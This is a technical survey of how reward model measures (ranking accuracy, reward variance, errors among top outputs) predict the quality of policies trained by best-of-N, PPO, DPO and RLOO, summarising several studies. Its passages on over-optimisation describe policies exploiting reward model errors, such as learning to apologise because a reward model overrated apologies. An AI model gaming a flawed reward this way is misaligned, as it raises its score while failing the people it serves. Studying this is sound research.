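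Training can also make very rare outputs common. Best-of-64 can make an output at most 64 times as probable, because it can only choose from the outputs it samples. For example, an output might have a starting probability of one in a million and score 2 points higher than all the others, which share one score. Only about one in 16,000 pools of 64 samples would contain this output, but the formula with β = 0.1 gives it a final probability of 99.8%. A real training run may never sample the output, and so may stop far short of the policy the formula predicts.

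If training makes a rare, bad output common because the reward model scores it highly, the model score keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training against a fixed learned model almost always raises the model score, but often raises the true reward only at first. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This fault hardly affects a rank correlation if only a few test responses contain apologies, but it can affect almost every response once a policy has learned to apologise.

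### Ten reward models that take turns as the black box

To find out which measures predict the result of training, researchers need many reward models and the true reward of the policy trained on each one. Wen and colleagues created ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model by reversing a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data. Each model served as the black-box reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

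They optimised a policy against each reward model using best-of-N selection with N = 1,280 and using PPO with no KL penalty. Best-of-N alone required scoring about 35 million responses. For each combination, they measured the result by the normalised drop ratio, the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved.

The first test was ranking accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark with one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. Across reward models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The most accurate reward model did not always give the best policy. Its policy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, while picking one of the nine models at random would average 0.31.

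The PPO correlation of 0.61 is not very stable. In an appendix on KL penalties, it falls to 0.48 for the same reward models with a penalty of zero and rises to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. Wen and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more predictable by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

They then collected five responses per prompt and compared several measures. The table shows how well each measure predicted the result of training a policy, with the standard deviation over 64 randomly sampled test sets.

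| Measure | Correlation with best-of-N result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Ranking accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
| Normalised top-1 reward | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
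| Expected calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Spearman correlation, NDCG, reciprocal rank and normalised top-1 reward predicted the policy's results about equally well. Their correlations with those results differed by at most 0.016 for best-of-N and 0.022 for PPO. Using five responses instead of two raised the correlation for ranking accuracy by slightly more, 0.021 for best-of-N and 0.029 for PPO, and cut the correlation's standard deviation by more than half. Expected calibration error, which measures whether larger score gaps go with more reliable preferences, had almost no correlation with the results.

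The average and maximum rewards are missing from the table because every reward model ranked the same five responses, so both are the same for every model.

The source of the responses mattered more than the choice among these measures. With two responses per prompt, the correlation for best-of-N was 0.75 on RewardBench's original responses, but between 0.64 and 0.70 when a single language model wrote all the responses. Responses from the policy's own starting model gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N (0.644) and the highest for PPO (0.648), so it is not clear that testing on the policy's own outputs helps.

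If the black box returns numbers, more responses per prompt are generally better than more prompts. Wen and colleagues found this for a fixed total number of scored responses. The advantage is smaller if people have to compare responses in pairs, because sorting five responses can take seven comparisons, enough to label seven prompts with two responses each. For a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped predict best-of-N, with quickly diminishing benefits, but made no significant difference for PPO.

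Wen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy should relate to over-optimisation in the simplest case, where the model score is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Their integral simplifies to

share of the gain in score that is real = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

where π is the number 3.14. An accuracy of 90% means that 90% of the gain is real, but the share is only 50% at an accuracy of 75% and 10% at 60%. Several of their reward models did not fit this curve. When the model with no reversed labels was the black box, the true reward hardly fell as optimisation increased. When the model with 15% of its labels reversed was the black box, it fell noticeably for nearly all the learned models, even at similar levels of accuracy.

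Reversed labels are only one source of error. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of data used to train the reward models, accuracy predicted the best-of-N result much less well than when the models varied in size. They suggest that the models that differed in training data were too similar in accuracy.

### Human votes after training

Frick and colleagues tested whether reward model measures predict what people think of the trained policy. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. The chat model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the preferred one, and one picked at random from the ranking became the rejected one. They trained the copies on these pairs with DPO, and users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chat models,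 then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

The best predictor was ranking accuracy on 16,038 pairs of responses that people had compared earlier, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the final ratings. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area. Accuracy on problems with checkable answers predicted the ratings less well. For example, InternLM2-20B was more accurate on these problems than the smaller InternLM2-7B (63% to 60%), but the policy trained with it was rated 31 points lower, which means that people would prefer it to the other policy only about 46% of the time.

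Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank 20 chat models, then measured the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the one from human votes. This correlation had almost no relationship with the final ratings. It differs from the Spearman correlation over a list of outputs, because a reward model can rank chat models well without being able to order several responses to the same prompt.

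Nine reward models are too few to give a precise correlation. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 with nine data points runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found this value by comparing many measures, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. Most of the policies were similar in quality. Four of the nine were rated slightly lower than the untrained chat model, although all four differences were within the margin of error.

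The experiment also can't show whether the size of the scores matters, because it used the reward models only to rank the 16 responses. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO, which generates new responses throughout training, may need a reward model with different qualities.

### Different results for best-of-N and PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared best-of-N and PPO on a larger scale. Most prompts in their benchmark have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. They tested 113 reward models on it and used each one to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The Pearson correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the scores of the responses they picked was 0.87.

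They also trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but all the reasonably good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Above a certain level, a better benchmark score did not predict a better policy.

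This was true only if the reward model and the policy had a similar origin. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores came from Llama Instruct, a different version of the language model behind Tulu, and training with them often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped considerably when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with a weaker KL penalty and with other benchmarks. They recommend applying the training method of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy, instead of using that reward model directly.

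Best-of-N resembles the benchmark much more than PPO does. In both the benchmark and best-of-16, a reward model picks one response from a fixed set generated without its influence. In PPO, the policy adapts to the reward model's errors over thousands of updates.

### Tests that predict over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a test that would predict over-optimisation itself. They took 14 public reward models and 500 mathematics problems, for which the true reward is simply whether the answer is correct. For each reward model, they drew a curve of the true reward, f, and a curve of the model score, g, as best-of-N selection moved further from the starting policy. Their measure of over-optimisation is the area between the two curves relative to the area under the true one:

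γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

where x is the square root of the KL divergence. If the model score rises exactly as much as the true reward, γ is 0, and if it always rises twice as much, γ is 1. Reward models with a lower γ gave better policies. The relationship with PPO results had an r² above 0.7, meaning that a straight line accounts for over 70% of the variation.

Measuring γ requires 1,024 responses to each problem, or over 500,000 scores per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 tests that need less computation to see which predicted γ. The table shows five of them, for a policy specialised in mathematics. Except in the last row, a reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above every incorrect one.

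| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | The same nine, averaging over pairs | 0.85 |

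The test in the first row, from RewardBench, barely predicts the result of training a policy. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length or style without checking the mathematics. Varied incorrect solutions made the largest difference.

The test that best predicted γ had an r² of almost 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while the best test for PPO had an r² above 0.83. Kim and colleagues found that requiring the correct solution to beat all the others worked well for best-of-N, where only the top-ranked response counts, but less well for PPO, which depends on a stable signal across many responses. This explanation is plausible, but with only 14 reward models, the gap between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

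### The spread of the scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a policy can learn extremely slowly even from a reward model with perfect accuracy. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy usually produces.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO raise an output's probability according to how far its score is above the policy's current average. If two outputs each have a probability of 0.5, scores of 1 and 0 are each 0.5 away from the average, while scores of 0.51 and 0.50 are each 0.005 away. The policy therefore starts to change 100 times more slowly with the second pair of scores. Rank measures don't reflect this difference because both pairs put the outputs in the same order.

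Multiplying all the scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help if the scores already covered a wide range and the largest differences were between outputs that the policy almost never produces. The paper therefore puts all reward models on the same scale before comparing their variance.

Its main theorem gives a minimum training time. The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true one, grows at least in proportion to

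(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum tenfold. The theorem applies to text generators in general but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. Because the variance depends on the policy's outputs, the paper also proves that one reward model can be better for one starting policy and worse for another.

In the main experiment, a large reward model, ArmoRM, served as the black box, and five smaller models learned from its preferences. The researchers also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the order of all outputs but reduced the gaps between their scores. They then used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each reward.

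| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Learned only from other models' outputs | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 1 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training data, one learned model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

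After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. These correlations appear to cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is generally harmful. In a second experiment with public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but not the true reward.

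An evaluator can calculate the variance without black-box rewards by using the reward model to score several of the policy's outputs for each input. The variance is useful alongside a rank measure but is a poor substitute for one, because a model that gives random scores can also have a high variance.

### Errors among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that ranking mistakes among the best outputs are the main cause of over-optimisation.

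They assume that the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting policy's outputs, which makes it the same as an output's rank. They also assume that the model score is a function f of the true reward and is spread evenly between 0 and 1 as well. If training reaches the best policy for a KL penalty of β, the expected true reward is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an output with score u. The formula is a weighted average, like the one for best-of-N selection, but its weights grow exponentially with the score. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores has 63% of the weight, and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%. The KL divergence depends only on β, so two reward models used with the same β move the policy equally far.

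The table shows the formula's results for a perfect model, a model that reverses the order of the best half of outputs, and one that reverses the order of the worst half. Both faulty models have a ranking accuracy of 75% and a Spearman correlation of 0.75.

| KL penalty β | Perfect order | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
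| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

As the penalty gets weaker, errors in the worst half stop mattering, while errors in the best half make the true reward rise and then fall. But a model that reverses only a small part of the order does limited damage. If it reverses only the best tenth, it can lower the expected reward by at most 0.1, because the policy still chooses outputs from that tenth.

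The assumptions leave out other causes of over-optimisation. If the score is a function of the true reward, two equally good outputs always have the same score. A model that overrates apologies violates this, because it scores a poor response with an apology higher than an equally poor one without. The theorem also doesn't address how long training takes, so it doesn't cover the problem of low variance.

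Zhang and colleagues tested their argument with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model writes for each prompt. A response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. They improved the rubrics by asking the language model what distinguished two responses and adding criteria that captured the difference. Some rubrics used pairs from a good model and others used pairs from a better one, which the paper calls "great". The table shows how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1, which served as the black-box reward, and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to medical questions over a stronger model's.

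| Rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Improved with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Improved with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Improved with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Improved with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

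Accuracy on high-reward pairs is below 50% in every row, but the rubrics may still be better than guessing, because Zhang and colleagues count a tie as an error and two good responses often meet exactly the same criteria. For example, a rubric that gives equal scores to 30% of pairs and orders 65% of the others correctly has an accuracy of 0.7 × 65% = 45.5%. Breaking the ties at random would raise its accuracy to 60.5%.

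The results broadly support the theory, because rubrics that were more accurate on high-reward pairs tended to produce better policies. However, the rubrics from diverse pairs produced the best policy despite being slightly less accurate on high-reward pairs than the rubrics from four great pairs. With 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.3 percentage points could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern for PPO, whose results were easiest to predict from pairs in which the preferred response ranked near the top and the rejected one near the middle. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs were those in which the preferred response ranked in the middle and the rejected one lower.

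### Errors that are harmless or helpful

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the course of training instead of its end point, and reaches a different conclusion about some errors near the top. It proves that underrating a fairly good output can help a policy find the best one.

In one of their examples, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre output has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01 for the best output and 0.2 for the mediocre one. The mean reward is then −0.62, so the best output is 1.62 above the mean and the mediocre one 1.42. In a policy with a separate parameter for each output, that parameter grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean. The rate is 0.016 for the best output and 0.284, about 18 times as high, for the mediocre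 one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre output. Once that output has nearly all the probability, the mean is close to 0.8 and the best output is very rare and only 0.2 above the mean, so progress almost stops.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, only the best output is above the mean, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single input, exact gradients and outputs that share no features. In a real language model, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre output resembles the best one, moving towards it doesn't necessarily prevent the policy from reaching the best one.

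They also identify two kinds of error that are usually harmless. The first is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average score, because training generally doesn't make such an output more common. (The exception is an excellent output scored that low, which the policy may never learn to produce.) The second is a wrong score for an output that the policy almost never produces. This result covers a limited training time, and the probability it allows for such outputs shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. It is consistent with the earlier example, in which an output with a probability of one in a million took over the policy, because that example describes the end point of training.

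Shang and colleagues used these results to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores a mistake if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For example, suppose the average is 0, the preferred response scores −2 and the rejected one −1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the stored responses are much worse than the policy's own, a reward model can get 100% by scoring them all below the policy's average, however badly it orders them.

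To test harm-aware accuracy, the researchers trained four language models by RLOO with each of 13 reward models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually led to a better policy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a useless measure would have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.29, so no single correlation in this range is clearly different from zero. Giving less weight to responses that the policy rarely produces didn't consistently help.

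These correlations are much lower than the 0.6 to 0.7 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong. Shang and colleagues chose public reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, and such models can also differ in their base models, their training data and the spread of the rewards they assign. An engineer choosing between public reward models faces a situation closer to the one Shang and colleagues tested.

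Mediocre outputs can be a problem even when a program calculates the reward exactly. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. They compared a reward that gave half a point for each instruction followed with one that gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit sometimes taught it only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's initial probability of following each instruction doesn't by itself determine which reward is better.
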